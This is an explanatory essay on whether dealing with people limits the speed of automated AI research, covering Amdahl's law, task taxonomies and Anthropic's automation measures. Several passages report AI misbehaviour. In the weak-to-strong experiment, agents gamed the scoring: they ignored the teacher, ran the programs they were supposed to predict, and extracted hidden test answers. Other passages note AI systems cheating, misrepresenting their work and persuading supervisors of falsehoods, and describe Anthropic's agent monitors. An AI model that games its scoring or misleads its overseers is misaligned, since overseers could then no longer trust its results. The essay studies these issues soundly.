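# Whether human-facing skills lie on the critical path of automated AI research

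## What would put a human-facing skill on the critical path?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems. The idea dates from the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI companies now work partly this way, using their own best models to help build the next ones. The report followed a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held with company researchers, academics and forecasters. In the AI research loop, AI systems help design, train and test better AI systems, which then help with the next round.

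AI research already uses a good deal of automated labour. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways for Anthropic and its rivals to track how much. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that, by Anthropic's measure, its Claude models led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic built this measure from some 15,000 model-development tasks, which are unlikely to include recruiting calls or funding rounds.

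If automated AI research requires work with people, and AI cannot do that work, then how fast people deal with each other limits how fast AI progresses, however good AI gets at writing code.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a lab wants its next model to write better mathematical proofs. A person or an AI system chooses a question to test, such as whether rewarding partial progress during training would help. Someone writes the code, and the lab runs the experiment on a small model first because compute, the computing capacity used to train models, run experiments and run AI workers, is expensive. Someone then judges whether any gain is real or the result of noise or a bug. After many such rounds, the lab combines the successful changes in one large training run, which can take months. It tests the finished model for ability and safety, then releases it to customers, often after its own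 researchers have been using it for a while.

Most accounts of what AI must master to automate this cycle list technical work. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, names the skills inherent to AI research as replicating results, chaining techniques to solve technical problems, and optimizing AI systems. Neither that list nor the seven steps above includes dealing with investors or job candidates. But as Toner and colleagues note, a lab also has to raise money, hire, buy or rent computing hardware, maintain it, and run an office. It also sells products, and the revenue helps pay for the next round of the cycle.

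### Skill with people, research taste and standing

A human-facing skill is skill at work whose outcome depends on how other people respond, such as persuading, managing, recruiting, selling or interviewing users. A recruiter can do everything right and still lose the candidate to a better offer. Debugging is not human-facing, because whether the program runs doesn't depend on how anyone responds.

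Research taste, the judgment about which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing, is often grouped with human-facing skills, but this is misleading when looking for bottlenecks because taste can be tested without having to persuade anyone. 80,000 Hours' careers guide, *How not to lose your job to AI*, lists management, strategy and research taste together as "leadership skills", which is sensible advice for a person because senior researchers need all of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of taste alone. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher's choice had sent a working session off course, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate Claude model that could see how the session ended then judged which choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best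 of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

Anthropic picked those moments because the human had chosen badly. On 127 others, where the human's move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. So taste may well be a late bottleneck, but if it is, the scarce people are scientists with good judgment, whether or not they have human-facing skills.

Standing is the legal or social authority to sign, to promise, or to answer for the result. An AI system might negotiate a data-centre lease better than any lawyer and still need a company officer to sign it. More training would not remove that requirement, but a change in law or custom might. Signing takes a minute, so the requirement slows a project mainly when the officer wants to understand the deal first.

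### Why a task can become critical without getting any slower

In project planning, the critical path is the longest chain of dependent steps, and a project can finish sooner only if a step on that path gets shorter. In a hypothetical project, coding takes 2 weeks, training 6 and evaluation 2, and each step has to wait for the one before. The lab also has to hire a specialist before the project can finish, which takes 8 weeks and can happen in parallel. The project takes 10 weeks, so hiring has 2 weeks to spare. A more skilled recruiter who filled the post in 6 weeks would not shorten the project.

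Suppose AI cuts the technical series from 10 weeks to 5. The hire still takes 8 weeks, so the project takes 8. The technical work is now twice as fast, but the project is only 1.25 times as fast. Further gains in coding or training would not shorten the project, while each week cut from the hire would shorten it by a week until the hire also takes 5.

Recruiting moved onto the critical path in this story because everything alongside it sped up, even though recruiting itself got no harder. A manager could have correctly observed in 2024 that hiring never delayed a model, but that would have been little evidence about a lab whose technical work runs twice or ten times as fast.

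### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the ceiling for work that runs in series: the share of a process that does not speed up caps the speed-up of the whole. Write *u* for the untouched share of the original time and *s* for the factor by which the rest gets faster. The overall speed-up is then

S = 1 / (u + (1 − u) / s)

If 5% of the work stays at human speed (u = 0.05) and AI does the other 95% ten times as fast, the work as a whole goes about 6.9 times as fast. If AI does its share a hundred times as fast, the overall speed-up is about 16.8. Even if AI's share took no time at all, the speed-up would reach a limit of 1 / 0.05, or 20.

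A forecast of a large speed-up therefore assumes that AI will leave very little of the work untouched. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman, who also worked on the Georgetown report, made this objection to AI 2027, a 2025 scenario whose model has AI eventually speeding up AI research 2,000-fold. By the formula, that is possible only if the untouched share is at most 0.05%, or one hour in a 2,000-hour working year. Newman added that in practice the law often becomes a constraint at speed-ups as small as twofold.

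Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work at every step, and critics dispute that assumption. The AI 2027 forecasters imagined an AI far better than people at choosing which experiments to run but worse than people at implementing them, so implementation got no faster. If implementation takes half of researchers' time, a simple reading of the law caps the overall speedup at a factor of two. Yet a lab that ran far better experiments could more than double its progress, because it would need fewer of them. Newman replied that AI research consists of many different activities, and that excellence in one will not always make up for slowness in another. Both points apply to work with people. A better model does not make an investor's board meet sooner, but it might let the lab get by on less money. Growth models handle this kind of substitution more carefully than Amdahl's law does.

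Human code review became a new bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code, which is what Amdahl's law would predict. The work as a whole still sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop more of it over the next year. The assessment is of limited help on human-facing work because, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis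 of particular bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether METR considered hiring or fundraising.

### Three tests

Whether a given kind of human-facing work sits on the critical path comes down to three tests.

One test is whether automated research would still need the skill, since some work with people exists only because people do the research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks, gives the example of a memo summarising key takeaways. Human researchers write such memos for one another, but AI systems might not need them if they have other ways to share what they found. Much of the management that a large research staff requires could also become unnecessary if the staff were automated.

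A human-facing task is less likely to be on the critical path if a lab can do it in advance or put it off. In the invented project, a lab that started the search for its specialist three weeks before the coding would have the hire in place by week 5, and the technical series would again determine how long the project takes. Similarly, a company can raise two years' funds before a burst of fast progress and leave the marketing until afterwards. This is much easier if the burst lasts months than if it lasts a decade. A lab also cannot prepare for needs it does not foresee, such as a sudden need for the cooperation of a government or a supplier.

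Whether AI can do a human-facing task depends on its skill and on whether people accept it in the role. An AI system may recruit poorly, or it may recruit well but meet a candidate who will only accept an offer from a human boss. Better models solve the first problem, but the second remains unless candidates change their minds.

Work stays on the critical path only if the loop needs it, the lab cannot reschedule it, and AI cannot do it at close to the speed of the technical steps. Whether work meets these conditions can change with the speed of the loop. For example, eight weeks of hiring run in parallel with a ten-week series of technical steps would not delay the loop, but it would if the series took five weeks.

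### Three claims that people run together

The claim that "AI will still need people skills" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The critical path can mean the path to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone, with compute and human staff held fixed. On this reading, a human-facing skill matters only if better algorithms depend on it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, studied the case in which hardware stays constant and AI systems able to replace any remote research worker take over the research. They concluded that such systems could plausibly produce dramatically more advanced ones within months. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his 2024 essay *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the series Situational Awareness,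 that only AI research needs to be automated, and that people can do its jobs fully virtually. This excludes robotics and wet-lab work but not all human-facing work, since persuading a hesitant job candidate can be done by video call.

Human-facing skills could also be on the critical path because the company needs them to survive. Even a fixed stock of chips uses electricity that someone has to pay for, and a lab that cannot keep its investors, customers or key staff may have to stop, however well its algorithms are improving. But this constraint applies over years, and a short enough intelligence explosion could be over before the money ran out.

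The claim that a human-facing skill is on the critical path can also be about what the finished AI must be able to do. AI 2027 defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, which includes persuasion and running a firm. Its forecasters treated this as a separate and distant milestone. Their median estimate was that getting there from an AI already vastly better than any human at AI research would take 95 years of work at human pace, though they expected AI to do that work far faster. Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed about this gap. Some found it self-evident that AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at most other things, while others expected it to need costly new data, or slow trial and error, in each new field. A model that negotiates badly is not superintelligent by AI 2027's definition, but that weakness may not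 slow a loop that is improving training algorithms.

People disagree about whether human-facing skills are on the critical path partly because they define "AI research" differently. When Newman objected that the work includes far more than designing and running experiments, one of the AI 2027 forecasters answered that their model covers everything researchers and engineers now do to improve AI's research ability, and mostly leaves out work they do not do. That would exclude most recruiting and fundraising. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepted that he had misread how much the forecast's "superhuman AI researcher" was meant to cover, though he still found the very high speed-ups hard to believe. People also disagree about what automated coding would lead to. A commenter on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, wrote that everyone agrees full automation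 takes more than coding, but some expect automated coding either to generalise to the other skills or to be enough to build them. Evidence is slow to change minds because, as Toner and colleagues found, one expert sees a stubborn weakness as a lasting barrier while another sees a software problem that somebody will fix by next year, and each can explain away the evidence the other cites.

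## Which tasks in AI research involve dealing with people?

Several organisations have listed the tasks that make up AI research, mainly to track how many of them AI can do. Most of these tasks are technical, partly because AI researchers work mostly on computers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the field "a primarily digital domain with many clear measures of success". Another reason is that the organisations set out to describe research and left out the other work that AI companies do.

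### What the lists contain

Economists usually track automation with O\*NET, a US government database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks. Its closest match for a researcher at a leading AI lab is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. Several depend on how other people respond, such as meeting managers and vendors to win their cooperation, asking users what they need from a system, and taking part in staffing decisions. But the descriptions are too broad for tracking AI research. The first task is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which, as Epoch AI pointed out, could cover almost everything an AI engineer does.

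Epoch AI drew on published work and brainstorming to write a narrower list of more than sixty tasks. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a short glossary entry, lists its six categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each category is divided into subcategories of tasks. Run, for example, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping the live service stable for customers. These tasks, like debugging, are not human-facing.

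Communicate is the only category whose name implies other people. Some tasks under Decide may be human-facing too, depending on who makes the decision. For example, Epoch AI mentions deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe (a method for improving a model after its main training). This takes research taste, and also persuasion if the researcher has to convince the manager in charge of compute. None of the six categories is for hiring, raising money or selling products.

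*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes much the same work but has no stage for communication. Researchers come up with ideas and rank them, design and run experiments, and analyse the results, which lead to new ideas. This description includes almost no human-facing tasks, while Epoch AI's list has a category where they are likely to be. Both cover the same kind of lab, so the difference comes from how each defines research.

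Tasks that sound technical can also involve dealing with people. The paper counts generating or collecting datasets as part of designing experiments. A lab can download some datasets or have a model write them. For others, it may have to persuade a publisher to license an archive, or find specialists willing to write and grade examples. Epoch AI's rule was to split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. By that rule, cleaning a dataset and getting permission to use it should be separate tasks.

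The number of human-facing tasks depends on how finely someone divides the work. Even a careful count would not show whether any of them is on the critical path, since one licence negotiation could delay a project more than a dozen coding tasks could.

### How much of the work AI already does

Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 according to how much of it current AI systems do:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
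|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example with lookups | Work much as before |
| 2 | Assists, speeding up or improving parts of the task | Do most of the work and review everything |
| 3 | Collaborates, doing large chunks | Direct closely, make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4 | Leads, doing most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
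| 5 | Works autonomously from end to end | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI called its ratings quite subjective. Anthropic then adopted the scale for its automation index, and used that index to find that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research.

According to IT之家, Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks found in a sample of internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. The company sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model then assigned the automation level.

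In August, Claude was at level 3 or above on more than 90% of the work. It led 26% and did none autonomously, so more than 64% was at level 3, where a person still directs the AI closely.

Human-facing tasks could be at any of these levels. The work where AI does least might include difficult meetings, or it might equally consist of hardware repairs. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that Anthropic will publish its measures regularly. If it also published the level of each category of work, outsiders could see whether work with people stays at level 2 while coding and analysis rise to level 5.

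The index covers model development, so it probably leaves out sales, hiring, fundraising and much of the work on products, which makes it a poor guide to the whole company. If model development took 60% of the company's staff time, the index tracked time exactly, and Claude led nothing elsewhere, Claude would lead about 16% of the company's work.

The sample probably also misses some human-facing work within the research teams because it came from written records. A conversation that settles a dispute over compute leaves less of a record than a code change, while agents log nearly everything they do. A Claude model that rates research from those records may therefore overstate how much of the work AI leads.

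A time-based measure can also understate how much a task slows a project. A manager might need ten minutes to approve an experiment but take a week to get round to it. The index would correctly count this as ten minutes of work, but a team with nothing else to do would lose a week.

Automation levels measure how much of the lab's own work AI does, which matters less when someone outside the lab has to respond. An AI system that negotiated a supplier contract without help from colleagues could be rated level 5 and still wait three weeks for the supplier's lawyers. Moving from level 3 to level 5 in debugging removes the person who was slowing the work down, but in a negotiation it may remove only one of the people causing delays.

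### What researchers say about their work

For its 2024 study *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Epoch AI spoke to eight researchers and engineers about their daily work and tests of how well AI agents can do AI research. Six predicted that AI systems able to solve the tests could significantly automate AI research. Some participants' descriptions of their work suggested that such systems might do the work that now fills half of researchers' hours.

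The other half does not necessarily consist of dealing with people. The two more sceptical participants objected that research relies on tasks that are more open-ended and challenging than the tests, so their doubts were mainly about research taste and difficult technical work. The study is only weak evidence that people skills don't matter, though, because eight people is a small sample and a conversation about technical tests is likely to draw out technical objections. One participant also warned that automating those hours might affect progress much more or much less than their number suggests.

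*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports a larger set of interviews, held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities. The interviews are better evidence of what researchers expect than of how they spend their days. Twenty of the researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly expected AI agents to develop from assistants into autonomous AI developers, but disagreed about what would happen after that. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers.

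For a 2025 study of daily work at the company, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and looked at how staff used its coding agent. Staff used Claude most often to fix code errors and to learn about the codebase. Learning about the codebase used to be partly human-facing, because a new engineer often had to find a colleague who knew the answer and had time to explain it.

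### Tasks that exist because the staff are human

Human-facing tasks in AI research fall into three groups: those that exist only because the staff are human, those that require dealing with outsiders, and those that involve setting goals or giving approval. Replacing human researchers with AI would affect each group differently.

Memos, meetings, mentoring and much of the work of coordinating projects exist largely because people have to share what they know with other people. Epoch AI gave coordinating five projects at once as an example of something that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, fail to capture. This currently takes human-facing skill because the projects are staffed by people, who can misunderstand each other, disagree or leave. AI agents would also need to coordinate, but their success would not depend on how people responded.

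AI can make a human-facing task unnecessary without learning to do it, as with asking colleagues about the codebase. Staff in Anthropic's study said they first asked Claude questions that they once took to colleagues, and some reported fewer chances for mentoring as a result. Claude could answer the questions itself, so it didn't need to be good at persuading a busy engineer to help.

While people still run the lab, however, AI might create more of this work. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude saved them a little time on each kind of task and greatly increased how much they produced. About 27% of their work with Claude was on tasks they would not otherwise have done. Somebody may have to explain the extra results to colleagues, decide which matter, and check that two teams haven't done the same thing. Memos and meetings could therefore take more time as AI improves, until AI systems replace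 the people who need those memos and meetings.

### Tasks that involve outsiders

A lab can't remove a task that involves outsiders by automating its own staff. A publisher can still refuse to license its archive, and a reviewer can still reject a paper. But AI can take over the lab's side of these tasks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes an early automated system that came up with its own ideas, tested them and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Peer review is human-facing by the definition used here, since the paper has to convince reviewers. But a lab can improve its models without publishing anything, so this result is better evidence of what AI can do than of what the loop needs.

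Working with outside evaluators is a more serious case, because outsiders have more reason to inspect AI research as it speeds up. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the automation index. Someone at the company has to agree terms with them, answer their questions and decide what they may publish.

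METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much two organisations may have to agree on. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. An AI system could draft proposals for what to cut, but both organisations would still have to accept the result.

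Whether inspection delays the loop depends on the rules. If evaluators study a model while the lab starts on its successor, a slow inspection takes some staff time but otherwise has little effect on the lab. If the lab has to wait for their conclusions before it can train or use the next model, inspection is on the critical path, and each week of it adds a week to the loop. A government could require this wait even if the lab's AI systems were very good at working with inspectors.

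Work with outsiders could also shrink if labs released less. Of the 25 researchers interviewed in August and September 2025, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. A lab that kept its best model to itself would have fewer customers to support for that model, though it would still need funding.

Recruiting and fundraising also depend on outsiders and may matter more than anything in this group so far. Neither Epoch AI's categories nor the stages in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* include them. Their omission is weak evidence that the loop can do without them, because neither list was made to identify what keeps a lab in business.

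### Setting goals and giving approval

Choosing a research goal takes taste, but persuading others to adopt it and getting a share of the compute to pursue it both involve dealing with people. Approving a training run also takes standing, because the manager who approves it accepts responsibility for it.

The definition of level 4 includes human approval, so the 26% of research and development that Claude led still involved human judgment throughout. In each of these tasks, the AI system has to present its work so that a person can tell whether to accept it, which a coding test doesn't measure. If the explanation is poor, the person may take hours to check work that took the AI minutes.

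Making AI systems more persuasive would be a risky way to speed up approval. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so people have to intervene. A persuasive system could get approval faster, but if it persuaded its supervisors of things that weren't true, they would catch fewer mistakes. Testing and clear records are a safer way to speed up approval because they make the work easier for people to check.

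A lab can also reduce how much checking people do. Anthropic has one monitoring system that checks agents' actions before they happen and another that checks them afterwards. According to IT之家, the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that the first system had blocked about one in 47,000. The second flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those, or roughly one in 2,000, go to a human reviewer.

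This is good evidence that a lab can supervise a very large number of routine actions without a matching number of human reviewers. It is weaker evidence about approving research, because stopping a dangerous command is a much narrower decision than judging whether an experiment was sound or whether the next model deserves months of compute. But decisions about goals and large training runs are much rarer, so a small group of people might be able to make them without slowing the research loop, provided they can trust the evidence that AI systems give them.

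### Tracking researchers' time

All such lists describe how people do AI research now. Epoch AI acknowledged that future AI systems might make progress by routes that don't resemble current human research, in which case a list of today's tasks would miss those routes. Memos might disappear, and negotiating with inspectors might become a large part of the job. This limitation matters more for human-facing tasks than for most others, because the amount of work with people depends on how many people the lab employs and how many outsiders it answers to.

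One way to keep up with these changes is to measure how researchers spend their time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking this alongside measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. Unlike a single survey, regular time records would show whether work with people is becoming a larger part of the job.

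Data on how researchers spend their time would need careful interpretation. Suppose a researcher completes one project a week, spending 30 hours on technical work and 10 on meetings, memos and approvals. AI then cuts the technical work to 10 hours per project. If the other work still takes 10 hours, the project takes 20 hours, and the human-facing share of the researcher's time rises from 25% to 50%. For this researcher, dealing with people has become the bottleneck.

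If AI also answers the questions that used to fill half of those meetings, human-facing work falls to 5 hours per project. The project then takes 15 hours, and the human-facing share still rises, to 33%, because technical work has shrunk even faster. To tell these two cases apart, a lab would have to record human-facing hours per project as well as their share of the week.

Separating the three groups of tasks in the records would also help. If hours spent on internal memos and meetings fall while hours spent on approvals hold steady, that would suggest that people stay involved because their judgment is needed, and that a lab could speed up by delegating more decisions. If time with outsiders holds steady instead, delegating decisions within the lab would do little to speed it up.

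Five of the eight participants in Epoch AI's 2024 interviews preferred to measure how much more productive AI tools make researchers, which is more direct than testing autonomous agents. A measurement over whole projects would include delays from meetings, approvals and outsiders without anyone having to list them first. It would not identify which of them caused the delay, so an evaluator would also need the time records.

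## Why might the loop be almost wholly technical?

Much of the human-facing work in AI research might disappear along with the human staff, so a list of today's tasks can't settle whether automated research would still need it. Several writers who expect fast AI progress have made claims that together imply it would disappear. According to these claims, a lab can check many research results by running code. It can copy AI workers instead of recruiting them, and the copies need no persuading, mentoring or meetings. It can keep using the computers it has already bought. Most progress comes from steady engineering, so the loop seldom has to wait for an exceptional person to have an idea. If all of this is right, the loop needs very little human-facing work, and it hardly matters whether AI could do that work.

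### Keeping score by running code

In *Takeoff Forecast*, which sets out the estimates behind the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divided AI software research into experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results) and experiment implementation (writing, running and monitoring the code). They expected AI to master implementation sooner because examples of code are plentiful and code is easier to grade.

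Anthropic's test of code optimisation shows how far this kind of grading can take a model. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. According to Import AI, the average speedup was 16.5 times in November 2025 and 30 times in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

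Anthropic warns that the speedup multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not predict the gain on a real training run. Comparisons between models, and with a person working on the same code, are more informative. The scoring is the important feature for the question of human-facing skills, because a timer and a set of checks decide which version is better and the model never has to persuade a reviewer.

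AI did less well on some other tasks that a computer can score. Import AI cites PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to improve small language models through further training. In April 2026 the best agents scored 25% to 28%, while versions of the same models tuned by human researchers scored 51%. The gap was in technical skill, so it is not evidence that the loop needs people skills.

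### Copies instead of colleagues

A lab can expand an AI research team without recruiting, by running more copies of a model it already has. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a lab that switches its training computers to running the finished model immediately gets a very large team. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the compute needed to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that within a few years the number would be many millions.

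A lab can run more copies of its model as training runs get larger. Under a standard rule for dividing training compute between model size and data, a training run *Z* times as large produces a model that needs about √*Z* times as much computing power to run. The computers used for training can then run about √*Z* times as many copies, so a training run 100 times as large would give a lab about ten times as many AI workers.

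Many copies of an AI system may still do little work if each one thinks inefficiently. Eth and Davidson considered early systems that need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of those would do the work of only a few thousand experts. They expected the computing time needed to fall quickly as software became more efficient.

Copies of an AI system would also remove much of the work of managing a team. In the Epoch AI essay *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that new copies can start with the same knowledge and instructions, and can share code and experiment logs, without years of education or onboarding. Unlike human researchers, they will presumably not be tempted to leave and found a competitor. Eth and Davidson add that an AI system could write a research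 plan and copy itself, so every worker carrying out the plan already understands it.

Some of this is already visible among people who work with AI. One employee quoted by Anthropic described working life before Claude as "a gift economy of small favors between humans", each of which created a little debt, whereas asking Claude creates none. AI systems also supervise one another. Clark points out in Import AI that one agent in a coding tool can direct several others with different specialisms.

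*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement on a much larger scale. By June 2027 in the story, a fictional company runs 250,000 copies of its best model as something like a corporation within the company, with its own divisions and managers. The human researchers give high-level feedback but spend most of their time trying to keep up with what the AI systems produce. Removing them would still slow research by half. The story is evidence only of what its writers expect, but they expect very fast progress and still kept people in the loop this late, mainly for research taste and planning.

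In the accompanying forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland also guessed that an AI able to do all the coding in AI research would make that part about 100 times as fast, but research overall only 5 times as fast. The remaining time would be spent waiting for experiments, discussing the results, and discussing what to try next. Fast coding alone would therefore not remove meetings, and these discussions are human-facing as long as people are having them. They expected a 25-fold speed-up from an AI that could also do the rest of a top researcher's job. The claim that copies need no meetings therefore depends on AI taking over the choice of experiments, which they expected to be harder to automate.

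### Compute in hand and steady engineering

Eth and Davidson hold hardware constant, which leaves investors and chip suppliers out of the argument. In their toy model, AI researchers write papers that show how to run each AI researcher on less compute. The same computers can then run more AI researchers, who produce papers faster. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. Progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows down if it takes more than twice as many.

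Nobody in this model has to be persuaded of anything, partly because the model leaves out a lab's running costs. A real lab may or may not be able to cover those without raising new money. The model supports the narrower claim that better software can speed up further research even if nobody agrees to sell the lab more chips.

Clark argued in Import AI that software improvements come mostly from "meat and potatoes" engineering, in which researchers take a system that works, scale up its data or compute, fix what breaks, and scale it up again. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come along only occasionally. He therefore thought that even relatively uncreative AI systems could improve themselves, though more slowly than inventive ones. He estimated at least a 60% chance that AI research could run without any human involvement by the end of 2028.

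Marina Favaro and Clark made a similar case for Anthropic. They argued that if people kept only the choice of direction, which the two projected would be a single-digit percentage of the work, each researcher would still steer far more work than before. But by Anthropic's automation index, people were still closely directing more than half of the company's model development in August 2026.

In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a critic of AI 2027 disputes how routine the work is, describing researchers who poke around in data, build intuitions and launch large training runs on a hunch. In one project, Tülu 3, a small set of artificial instruction-following examples also improved a model's mathematics and reasoning, which the critic calls a lucky find that simple optimisation would not have produced.

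A commenter replied that AI 2027 already allows for messy research, because it forecasts the largest speed-ups only once AI matches the best researchers at everything they do, including working with messy data. On this reading, the dispute is about how hard such an AI would be to build. Human-facing skill doesn't play much of a role in either position, because a good hunch about a dataset is a matter of research taste. The critic does call AI development "still a very human problem", but is referring to how competition between companies and countries drives progress. Competition gives a lab a reason to speed up its loop, whether its researchers are people or AI systems.

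### Nine agents against two researchers

The clearest demonstration so far of an almost wholly technical loop is an April 2026 experiment. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This problem stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The teacher makes mistakes, and a good method gets the strong model to learn the task without copying them.

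They scored each method by how much of the gap in performance it closed. Write *W* for the weak teacher's performance, *C* for the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, and *S* for its performance when trained with the method. The score is then

(S − W) / (C − W)

A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

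Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. The nine agents scored 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000. Each agent worked on its own machine, proposed ideas, ran experiments, and submitted predictions to a server that scored them. The agents shared findings on a forum and uploaded their code for one another to use, but did not meet with people to decide what to try next.

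The contest was not quite even, because the people tuned published methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work 112. Cheap extra hours are one benefit of automating a lab, but they mean that the scores do not compare skill per hour.

The results also transferred unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method, developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. Their next-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. This was a simple test of a single idea, so a better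 attempt might work. For now, the experiment shows that agents can do excellent research on small models when there is a clear score, but it is weaker evidence that they can improve the models a company sells.

### Who chooses the problem and the score?

An obvious objection to the technical case is that people made the important contributions to this experiment. They chose the problem, designed the scoring and gave each agent a starting direction. Anthropic said it had deliberately picked a problem that was "unusually well-suited to automation" because it had a single objective measure of success.

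They may well have been, but they mostly took judgment. The scoring, for example, had to withstand agents that looked for ways around it. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs whose correctness they were supposed to predict. Agents also worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks.

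Wen and colleagues concluded that the key bottleneck in this kind of research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. The designer needs to anticipate how a score could mislead, and being persuasive is little help with that. Persuasion would help in a company where the designer had to convince colleagues to adopt the evaluation, but the two people and nine agents in this study did not face that problem.

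AI may also take over some of the judgment. Anthropic suggests that enough cheap experiments could make up for a lack of research taste, since agents can try directions that an experienced researcher would reject. Wen and colleagues found that several directions they had expected to fail in fact worked. The approach depends on a reliable score, though, because without one nobody can tell which ideas succeeded.

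Evidence about models' research taste is mixed. In a test where Anthropic's models suggested next steps for research sessions, the best model's suggestions beat the person's choice 64% of the time when the person had gone off course, but models won only about 20% of the time when the person had chosen well. With equal numbers of good and bad human choices, the average would be about 42%. The company argues that research is largely a chain of such decisions, so it treats the models' improvement on this test as an early sign that they could eventually run investigations by themselves.

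The sessions in the test came from technical investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. A model could do very well on them and still be bad at running a meeting. If its suggestions kept improving, though, researchers would need fewer meetings about what to try next.

### When nobody supplies a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) tested agents on questions with no automatic measure of success. The study took the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for computing. The human researchers then graded the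 results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

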